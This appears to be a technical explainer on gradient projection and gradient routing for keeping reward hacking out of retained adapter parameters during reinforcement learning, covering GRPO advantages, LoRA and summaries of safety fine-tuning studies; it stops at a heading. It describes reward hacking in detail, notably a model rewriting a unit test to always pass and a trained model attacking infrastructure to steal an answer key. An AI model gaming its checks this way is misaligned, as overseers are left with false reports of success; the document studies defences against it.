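# Gradient projection and gradient routing for keeping reward hacking out of shared adapter parameters during reinforcement learning

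## Background: reward hacking, policy gradients and low-rank adapters

Gradient projection and gradient routing are techniques for controlling how each training example changes a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers have begun to use both against reward hacking in language models. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score, called the reward, is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

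Gradient projection removes part of the update that an attempt at reward hacking produces. Gradient routing sends the update to extra parameters that the developer deletes after training. Both methods allow some reward hacking during training, so their success depends on whether the remaining parameters encode it.

### A coding example

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, train a model on small arithmetic puzzles in Python. In one puzzle, the model receives a solution file and a test file. The solution file contains the numbers 44, 19 and 35, the target 98, and an empty slot for an expression that must use each number exactly once. The test file contains a function that checks which numbers the expression uses, evaluates it and compares the result with 98. The model must return both files and gets full reward if the returned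 solution passes the returned test.

The honest answer is 44 + 19 + 35. But the model can replace the test with a function that always returns "true", put anything in the slot, and get the same reward. Ward and colleagues keep a copy of the original test so that they can count how often the model cheats afterwards. They never use that copy in training, because in practice a developer has no perfect check to train on.

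There is a formal version of this, due to Skalse and colleagues, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) restate in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Call the model a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward the policy earns in training and $J^*(\pi)$ the average it would earn under the reward the developer really has in mind. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

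$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

A model that solves 60% of the puzzles honestly gets a training reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. A model that always rewrites the test and never solves a puzzle gets a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the puzzle is hackable. This definition concerns only the rewards. Whether training shifts a model from honest arithmetic to rewriting tests depends on what the model tries and how the updates change the model in response.

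Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. They found that in simulated security tests the model would attack outside infrastructure to steal an answer key. Among current models, the security company Gray Swan measured cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

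### Why the update cannot tell the hack from the honest answer

Most of the experiments that matter here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It belongs to the family of policy gradient methods. For each sampled answer, or rollout, one computes the gradient of its log-probability, $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. This is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ in order to make answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$ more likely. One then multiplies each gradient by a number called the advantage, positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for the rest, and averages:

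$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i\, s_i .$$

"Better than expected" needs a baseline. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate one. GRPO avoids that expense by sampling a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

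Every token of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The full objective also clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from a reference model. Neither term depends on whether an answer is honest.

Now take four rollouts for the puzzle above. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 + 19 + 35, test untouched | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
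| Test rewritten so that it always passes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 44 + 35 − 19, test untouched | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 44 × 19 − 35, test untouched | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The update is therefore $g = \frac{1}{4}(s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{hack}} - s_{\text{wrong 1}} - s_{\text{wrong 2}})$, in which the honest answer and the hack have the same sign and weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage can take only two values within a group, one shared by all successes and one shared by all failures. A hack that earns a reward of 1 therefore always gets the same advantage as an honest success in its group.

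Variants of the formula do not help. Some implementations divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 here. The variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division altogether and gives ±0.5. The hack and the honest answer still tie, as they must under any rule that sees nothing except the reward. (They tie in their coefficients. The parameter changes themselves differ, since the two answers contain different tokens. The original GRPO objective also averages over a rollout's length, so each token of a short hack gets a larger push than each token of a long honest solution.)

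Over many steps, training comes to favor the hack despite the tie, because rewriting a test works every time and arithmetic does not. Suppose a later group contains two hacks, one honest success and one honest failure. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the hacks and the honest success get +0.58 each and the failure gets −1.73. The total is +1.15 for the two hacks and −1.15 for the two honest attempts. The more the honest attempts resemble each other, the more the group pushes the model away from trying the arithmetic at all.

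Li and colleagues prove something close to this for a policy that chooses among three actions and follows an averaged version of GRPO's updates. If two actions earn equal credit when they succeed, but one succeeds more reliably, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the more reliable one, even if the other starts out far more likely. Their example is a bonus for short answers competing with a reward for correct ones, but the proof also applies to a hack that always works. Once all four rollouts for a prompt are hacks, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update that could move the model away from the hack.

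A developer can try to break the tie by lowering the reward of rollouts that a monitor flags as hacks, but the hacks that the monitor misses then tend to get the highest reward. Projection and routing intervene later, between the gradient and the parameters. As Ward and colleagues point out, the GRPO loss is a sum over rollouts once the advantages are fixed, so the training code can compute $s_{\text{hack}}$ separately and treat it differently from $s_{\text{honest}}$.

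### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, the addition to a weight matrix $W$ is a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx .$$

Here $x$ is the input to a layer and $h$ its output. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $r$ is far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. (In practice a constant multiplies $BA$, which matters little for what follows.)

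The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. $A$ maps the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ uses them as coefficients in a sum of its $r$ columns, so for any input the adapter can shift the layer's output only within the space those columns span. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

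A low-rank adapter can still learn new skills, so it can presumably also learn a hack such as rewriting a test. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 wide. For reinforcement learning in particular, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

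During training $W$ receives no gradient at all; the optimiser changes only $A$ and $B$. Rottman and colleagues write out what each of them receives. Their derivation is for a single-layer classifier, but the chain rule gives the same expressions for a LoRA layer inside a larger model. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the layer's output. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = (B^\top \delta)\,x^\top .$$

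The gradient for each of $A$ and $B$ has the other matrix as a factor. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Only $B$ changes on the first step, because the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$ and is therefore zero. Early in training, what the adapter learns thus depends on the random directions onto which $A$ projects the input.

LoRA is convenient here because subtracting $BA$ from the combined matrix removes the adapter and gives back exactly $W$. It remains an open question whether this also removes a particular behaviour.

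Adapters other than LoRA can also allow this. Ward and colleagues add new neurons beside each of the model's feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process one token position at a time. The original layers stay frozen, and the new neurons can be switched off.

### Shared and quarantine parameters

Suppose the developer trains two adapters at once. The shared parameters, which the developer keeps, are meant to hold the skill. The quarantine parameters are meant to hold the hack, and the developer deletes them before deployment. The pseudonymous researcher wassname (2026), in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, builds this split out of two LoRA adapters. With $S$ for shared and $Q$ for quarantine, each adapted matrix is

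$$W + B_S A_S + B_Q A_Q \ \text{ in training,} \qquad W + B_S A_S \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Ward and colleagues split their added neurons in the same way and call the two parts the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Ablation means switching off or deleting the quarantine part.

In both designs, the two adapters are active together when the model samples its rollouts. The model may therefore keep rewriting tests throughout training and earn full reward for it. The aim is only to keep the shared parameters from learning to do this. That requires the training method to treat the two adapters differently, because an ordinary update changes both. When both sit on the same matrix, they even receive the same $\delta$ and the same $x$.

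Projection changes the direction of an update. The developer picks a direction $v$, of length one, that seems to correspond to hacking, and subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along it:

$$g' = g - (g \cdot v)\,v .$$

Some methods instead keep only the part of $g$ that lies within a set of trusted directions. A mask determines which parameters receive the update without changing its direction. For a flagged rollout, it sets the gradient of the shared parameters to zero and leaves the gradient of the quarantine parameters unchanged.

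A two-parameter example illustrates the difference between projection and masking. Suppose the gradient is $(2, 1)$. If the hacking direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, projection removes $(1.5, 1.5)$ and leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. Both parameters still change, but the second now moves in the opposite direction. If instead the first parameter is shared and the second is a quarantine parameter, a mask leaves $(0, 1)$, so the shared parameter does not change. A mask is also a projection, onto the axes of the parameters it leaves open. In practice, though, projection requires identifying the bad direction in parameter space, while masking requires identifying the bad rollouts.

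Masking and projection also fail in different ways. In the four-rollout example, if a monitor flags the rewritten test, the shared parameters' update becomes $\frac{1}{4}(s_{\text{honest}} - s_{\text{wrong 1}} - s_{\text{wrong 2}})$, restricted to those parameters. If the monitor misses it, the mask has no effect on that step and the update includes $s_{\text{hack}}$ in full. A projection could still remove the missed hack's contribution if that hack pushes the parameters in the same direction as the known hacks.

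However, honest and dishonest rollouts have much in common. In the puzzle above, both must return two files as valid JSON. If the chosen direction includes some of that shared skill, projection also removes it from the honest rollouts' updates, whereas a mask withholds it only from the flagged rollouts' updates.

### Three senses in which a split can survive

Whether a split "works" is ambiguous, and the experiments in this field often settle one version of the question while leaving the others open. It helps to ask about survival at three different times:

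1. During training, the split survives if undetected hacks do not enter the shared parameters. The flagged ones are the easy case, since a mask keeps them out by construction.
2. At ablation, it survives if deleting the quarantine parameters removes the hack and leaves the skill in place.
3. Afterwards, it survives if further training does not quickly bring the hack back.

A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Unflagged honest rollouts normally update both sets of parameters, so the quarantine adapter can end up holding part of the model's arithmetic skill. Ablating it might then make the model much worse at the puzzle, even if the shared parameters contain no trace of hacking. Undetected hacks might also leave traces in the shared parameters that have no visible effect without the quarantine adapter. The ablated model would then show no hacking in any test, but might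 need only a little more training to start hacking again.

This also means that a low hack rate with the quarantine switched off is indirect evidence about what the shared parameters contain. The evidence is stronger when the experimenter repeatedly counts, during training, hacks of the kinds that the monitor could not flag.

If the developer deletes the quarantine and resumes training on the same flawed reward, the hack may well return simply because it still earns reward, as it would in a model that had never cheated. Testing whether the hack survived the deletion therefore requires a comparison model with no history of hacking, trained on the same puzzles with the same reward and starting at a similar level of skill. A hack that returns after 50 steps counts against the split only if the comparison model takes noticeably longer to find it.

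## 2020 to early 2026: gradient surgery, or removing the part of an update that conflicts

The name "gradient surgery" comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two tasks' gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step following one task's gradient worsens performance on the other task.

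Conflict between gradients does little harm by itself, because their sum is still the right direction for the total loss. Yu and colleagues argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than expected from their gradients.

Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), checks the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of each pair of tasks. If $g_i \cdot g_j < 0$, it subtracts from $g_i$ its component along $g_j$:

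$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j .$$

It does the same to $g_j$, using the original $g_i$. If the dot product is zero or positive, both gradients stay unchanged. The training code then adds the results and passes the sum to its usual optimiser.

If two tasks have gradients $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the dot product is −2. PCGrad changes $g_1$ to $(2, 2)$ and $g_2$ to $(-0.4, 1.2)$, so each is at right angles to the other task's original gradient. To first order, a step improves a task in proportion to the step's dot product with that task's gradient. The plain sum of the gradients, $(2, 2)$, improves the first task by 8 units and the second by nothing, while PCGrad's sum, $(1.6, 3.2)$, improves the first by 8 and the second by 1.6. Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

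In this example, projection is equivalent to giving the two losses different weights, since $(1.6, 3.2)$ is exactly $1.2\,g_1 + 2\,g_2$. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the task gradients, with weights of at least one that change from step to step. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stops, even at a poor solution. Yu and colleagues think that the noise in small batches makes this unlikely in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on a random task order casts some doubt on whether the conflicting part is always the part to remove.

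### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula when a company fine-tunes its model on data that customers upload. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. At each step, the company computes one gradient from the customer's data and an alignment gradient from a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe replies. When the two conflict, SafeGrad projects the customer's gradient and then adds the alignment gradient unchanged. If $g_1$ above is the customer's gradient and $g_2$ the alignment gradient, the update is $(2, 2) + (-1, 1) = (1, 3)$. This too is a reweighting, $g_1 + 2g_2$. The projection adds the first $g_2$, which is just enough to cancel the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the alignment gradient, and SafeGrad then adds the second.

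Yi and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each customer dataset had 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task. With sentiment classification as the task, Gemma gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the proportions of harmful training examples. Mixing trusted examples into the data without projection reduced this to 23%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4%. Task accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

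SafeGrad also changes the alignment loss, so projection doesn't account for all of that improvement. The new loss penalises the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on the trusted prompts, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved. With 20% harmful data, 32.7% of answers were unsafe with mixing alone, 11.7% with projection and an ordinary loss on the refusal texts, and 4.4% with projection and the KL loss. Projection seems to help by itself, but measuring how much it contributes to the 4.4% result would require a run with the KL loss and no projection.

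The conflict that SafeGrad removes is surprisingly small. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with clean customer data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all of the data was harmful. At −0.05, the removed component has 5% of the gradient's length. Apparently a component that small is enough to erode a model's refusals if its direction stays the same across updates.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, remove a whole subspace instead of one direction. Their method, SPF, computes the gradient of a single refusal example at each step. It treats this gradient as a set of matrices, one per weight matrix, and uses singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions that account for most of each one. If the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SPF removes those directions from it:

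$$G = G_u - U_k U_k^\top G_u .$$

Here $G_u$ is the customer's gradient for one weight matrix, the columns of $U_k$ are the safety directions, and $k$ is about 10. Unlike SafeGrad, SPF does not add the safety gradient to the update. It also removes parts of $G_u$ that lie in the safety subspace but do not oppose the safety gradient, so it is more than a reweighting.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and measured how often each model then complied with malicious instructions:

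| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |

Projection kept each model almost exactly as safe as it had been before training, even Mistral, which was less safe to begin with. On math data, it lowered Llama's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (84.7% against 84.9%). The math runs also made the models safer than before. Mistral's compliance fell to 1.8%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to steps on which the two gradients agreed and SPF did not change the update.

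Projection can also protect abilities from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, train a model to refuse harmful requests, and remove the part of each safety gradient that lies in a subspace for general capability. They estimate this subspace from two gradients, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and the other from 200 examples of truthful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety fine-tuning raised a score for resisting jailbreaks from 44.8 to 90.5, but lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 0.8%. With projection, the jailbreak score was 87.4 and SimpleQA accuracy was 3.6%. Projection gave almost no protection on AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to adversarially altered text, where performance fell from 77.6 to 69.5 without projection and to 69.7 with it.

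### Why safety gradients look low-rank

SPF can use a small subspace because safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten largest singular values accounted for 85% to 90% of a safety gradient's squared size, compared with 32% to 48% for math and code gradients. The directions from one refusal example also overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If gradients from reward hacks were similarly concentrated, a developer could perhaps find the directions to remove from a handful of known hacks.

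But the concentration may come partly from refusals all sounding alike. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested this in October 2026 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a slightly different measure: how much of the variation among 200 examples' gradients ten directions could capture. The figure was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals, 57% for harmless prompts with the same refusals, and 29% for the same harmless prompts with helpful answers. Repetitive answers therefore account for much of the effect, though the harmful prompts also contribute.

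A test function that always returns "true" is about as repetitive as a refusal, and its gradients might well be low-rank too. Hacks that exploit a different flaw in each problem would produce more varied text, so there is less reason to expect their gradients to share a few directions.

### A comparison with simpler methods

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to learn from a dataset without also learning an unwanted disposition from it. Three of them use some form of projection or orthogonality:

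- Gradient projection makes the task gradient orthogonal to the gradient on a small alignment dataset.
- Safe LoRA projects the adapter's weight changes, rather than its gradients, onto a "safety-aligned subspace". It derives this subspace from the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base model, and a developer can apply it after training.
- O-LoRA trains one adapter on alignment data and another on task data, and pushes the two to occupy orthogonal low-rank subspaces.

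The goal of the first experiment was to train Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. With about 300 alignment examples, the best trade-offs came from a plain KL penalty and from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither method uses projection. SafeGrad combines projection with a KL loss, so this result makes it more plausible that much of SafeGrad's effect comes from the KL loss.

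The second experiment had the opposite result. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user was never wrong, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The alignment data showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty, although the error bars over six training runs were wide.

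Safe LoRA did poorly in both experiments, and O-LoRA did so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. They suspect that Safe LoRA failed on flattery because the difference between an aligned model and its base encodes refusal, while ordinary post-training probably makes flattery worse. A subspace that protects one good behaviour may therefore not protect another. O-LoRA's failure suggests that making two adapters orthogonal does not ensure that they hold different behaviours.

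### Would surgery keep out a reward hack?

All of the safety experiments above use fixed datasets. None of them trains a model by reinforcement learning on a reward it can hack, so the case for using gradient surgery in that setting rests on analogy. The analogy is weakest at the first step, choosing a gradient to protect or exclude.

Refusing and complying are alternative answers to the same prompt, so a gradient that makes one more likely tends to make the other less likely. Honest solutions and hacks are also alternatives, but in the coding puzzle both must return two valid files. Suppose one parameter controls this formatting, a second controls arithmetic and a third controls rewriting the test. Training on an honest answer might then change the parameters by $(2, 1, 0)$, and training on a hack might change them by $(2, 0, 1)$. The dot product of these updates is 4, which is positive,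 so a method that acts only on conflicts leaves the hack's update unchanged, including the part that makes rewriting the test more likely.

Dropping the condition and always projecting gives a worse result. Removing the honest direction from the hack's update leaves $(0.4, -0.8, 1)$, which keeps the part that rewrites tests unchanged and now also weakens the arithmetic. Real gradients will not separate this cleanly, and hacks and honest answers may well conflict on some prompts. Still, protecting a skill is different from preventing the model from learning a hack alongside it.

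The developer could instead exclude the direction of a known hack, here $(0, 0, 1)$. This requires examples of the hack, and a direction that leaves out the shared formatting skill. The formula is also indifferent to sign, so it would remove updates that make the hack less likely along with those that make it more likely. A developer can fix that by projecting only when the update would strengthen the hack. (A method from May 2026 avoids the need to describe the hack by projecting onto a trusted subspace instead.)

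Even a known hack may not have a single gradient direction. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) computed gradients for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on two datasets containing identical insecure code. In one, the user explains that the code is for teaching or security research. Gradients were often similar within a dataset and often orthogonal or opposed between datasets. Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them, and if that mean covers both datasets, subtracting it makes any two distinct groups look more opposed than they are. Still, the gradients seem to depend on the request as well as the code, so a direction estimated from test-rewriting in one kind of prompt might miss the same edit in another.

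#### The guarantee is local

Suppose that the developer does have the right gradient. Let $L_s$ be the loss to protect and $g'$ the projected update. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$L_s(\theta - \eta g') = L_s(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_s(\theta) \cdot g' + O(\eta^2).$$

Projection makes the middle term zero. The remaining error depends on how sharply the loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues bound it by a constant times $\eta^2 \lVert g' \rVert^2$ per step. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps roughly halves the total bound, so this error is manageable.

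A larger problem is that the middle term is zero only for the examples on which the developer measured the gradient, and only at the current parameters. It may not be zero for other examples, and smaller steps do not help because they reduce the learning at least as much as the error. Sun and colleagues found evidence of both limitations. In their DPO runs, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.9% with only the gradient for helpful answers, 3.2% with only the gradient for truthful answers, and 3.4% with both, refreshed every five steps. When they computed the subspace once and never updated it, accuracy was 1.5%, about the same as without projection. The reference data does not always need to match so closely, though. In supervised fine-tuning, a subspace from math problems alone also restored SimpleQA accuracy, to 3.4%.

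Reinforcement learning probably makes a subspace outdated faster, because the model generates its own training data and may discover new hacks. A subspace estimated from hacks that the monitor already detects is not guaranteed to cover new ones.

#### The optimiser can turn the gradient back

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. This can undo part of a projection. In the first example, projection changed $g_1$ to $(2, 2)$, which is orthogonal to $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. If the second entry has typically been twice as large as the first, the optimiser halves it relative to the first and the step becomes $(2, 1)$. Its dot product with $g_2$ is −1, so the update once again hurts the second task. (Without projection the rescaled step would be $(3, 0.5)$, with a dot product of −2.5, so the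 projection still does some good.)

Chen and colleagues measured this effect in three models. Their method, GOAL, fine-tunes a model to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, and removes the part of those examples' gradients that lies in the refusal subspace. After AdamW's rescaling, 3.6% to 4.7% of the projected gradients' length was back in the refusal subspace, which was 84% to 89% less than without projection. SPF also worked well with AdamW, although its theory assumes plain gradient descent.

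The leak therefore appears tolerable in supervised fine-tuning, but it is hard to call negligible, because in SafeGrad's experiments a conflicting component with 5% of the gradient's length accompanied a severe loss of safety. The leak's effect depends on whether it points the same way at every step or varies and mostly cancels out, which cannot be determined from its length. A developer could avoid the rescaling problem by projecting the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient. Rescaling affects masks less, because a zero entry stays zero, although momentum from earlier steps can still move a masked parameter.

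#### The removed part has nowhere to go

Gradient surgery discards the component it removes, rather than storing it in a quarantine adapter that can be deleted after training. The hack still earns full reward, so every new batch that contains one produces a gradient towards hacking, which the projection must remove each time.

Mistakes can also compound in reinforcement learning. An error that makes the hack slightly more likely leads the model to sample it more often, so the next updates reinforce it more. SafeGrad's experiments did not include this feedback loop because the share of harmful examples was fixed in advance. Gradient routing, which researchers began to develop in 2024, keeps the hack's gradient but sends it to the quarantine parameters.

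## 2024 to 2025: gradient routing and the evidence for absorption

In ordinary training, every example can change every trainable parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the developer choose which parts of a network learn from which examples. The whole network still produces each prediction, but the method intervenes in the backward pass, when the training code computes how to change each parameter.

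The obvious alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, or deleting the unwanted examples before training. Filtering is hard to improve on when the labels are perfect, but if a developer recognises only half of the unwanted examples, the model still learns from the other half. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that routing does better in this case because of an effect they called absorption, in which the region of the network that receives the recognised examples also learns most of the unwanted behaviour from the unrecognised ones. A routing defence against reward hacking depends heavily on absorption, since the mask has no effect on a hack that the monitor misses.

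### Masking the backward pass

Backpropagation computes how the loss $L$ depends on each intermediate quantity $v$ in the network. It does so by adding up a contribution from every quantity $u$ that uses $v$ directly. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one data point $z$ to the next:

$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial} L(z)}{\widetilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha^{z}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\widetilde{\partial} L(z)}{\widetilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v} .$$

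The recursion starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the recursion is the ordinary chain rule. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along its connection. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the gradient, so the parameters behind the connection get worse at the example.

In practice this takes about one extra line of code per layer. If $h$ is a layer's output and $m$ is the mask, the code replaces $h$ with

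$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h),$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operator, passes on a value but has a derivative of zero. The value of $h'$ equals $h$ whatever the mask is, while its derivative with respect to $h$ is $m$. With four neurons and the mask $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, all four contribute to the prediction, but the gradient flows back through only two of them.

A mask alone does not guarantee that the two regions will hold different information. Cloud and colleagues tested for this separation in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the image. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of those numbers and 5–9 to the second half, and trained an extra decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. The decoder failed on 0–4, with an average pixel error of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for 5–9.

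That clean split depended on a penalty that pushed the numbers in the code towards zero. In a variant with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, removing the penalties lowered the error on 0–4 from 0.33 to 0.09. Filtering had the same problem without a penalty. When an autoencoder trained only on 5–9, a decoder could still rebuild 0–4 well from its code. Presumably the two groups share so many strokes and curves that a code for one mostly works for the other.

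### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned the idea into a three-step procedure for language models. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted the model to be unable to predict stories mentioning trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data.

1. **Expand.** Add 64 new neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
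2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forest stories, reduce or reverse the gradient to the original neurons in those layers, and leave the new neurons' gradient alone.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

The routing weight depended on the word. For "tree", which appeared only in forest stories, the original neurons received the gradient multiplied by −0.75. Words common in all stories, such as "the", kept their normal gradient, and the weight for "bird" was in between.

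The experimenters then hid the labels on a random share of the forest stories, so the training code treated those stories as ordinary ones. Whenever labels were missing, routing and ablation raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. The difference remained after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. A control model that went through expansion and ablation without routing barely changed, so deleting neurons alone was not enough to produce the effect.

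The procedure also reduced performance on the other stories, in proportion to how much data the experimenters routed. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without forest stories wrote a fluent tale about an oak named Bob who buys thread at a shop. The ablated model's version lapsed into broken sentences.

Preliminary measurements suggest that the reversed gradients had not simply taught the original neurons to avoid words like "tree". If they had, the ablated model's extra loss should have fallen on those words. Instead, compared with the filtered model, the ablated model was slightly better on the routed words and worse on the remaining words in forest stories.

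A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and 1.9 on general web text, so the damage was not specific to virology. After a short repair on general text and twenty steps of retraining on two virology documents, virology loss was 0.18 above its original level and general loss only 0.03 above. This comparison favours the method, because the model was retrained on thousands of general passages but only two about virology. A fairer test retrained the model on its original mixture of data. General loss then returned almost to its original level, while virology loss stayed about 0.1 higher.

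### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues break absorption into three parts:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features then take part in the model's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, and reduce the errors on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the model does not learn the same features elsewhere.

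A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a network uses some feature with strength $a_S b_S + a_Q b_Q$. The first product belongs to the shared parameters and the second to the quarantine parameters. Each is a one-number version of an adapter $BA$. The right strength is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Labelled examples have already raised $a_Q$ and $b_Q$ to 0.8, while $a_S$ and $b_S$ are still at 0.1. The total strength is 0.65, so the error is 0.35.

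An unlabelled example then updates all four numbers. Without the quarantine parameters the error would be 0.99. With them it is about a third of that, so every update is about a third as large. The two pairs also grow at very different rates. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so a small step increases each pair's product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$. That sum is 1.28 for the quarantine pair and 0.02 for the shared pair, so the quarantine product grows 64 times as much.

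The quarantine parameters must be active during the forward pass for either effect to occur. One of the clearest results in the story experiment fits this. Cloud and colleagues also tried DEMix, an architecture with one set of neurons for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, in which only one set is active at a time. When labels were missing, deleting the forest neurons made the model no worse at forest stories. The forest neurons had been inactive on the unlabelled forest stories, so the other set had learned those stories in full.

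Routing can also capture related material that the labels didn't cover. In a 303-million-parameter model, the experimenters routed a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the vector that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. This is suggestive, but the names of American states occur in such similar contexts that they'd probably have similar representations in any language model.

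### The gridworld test

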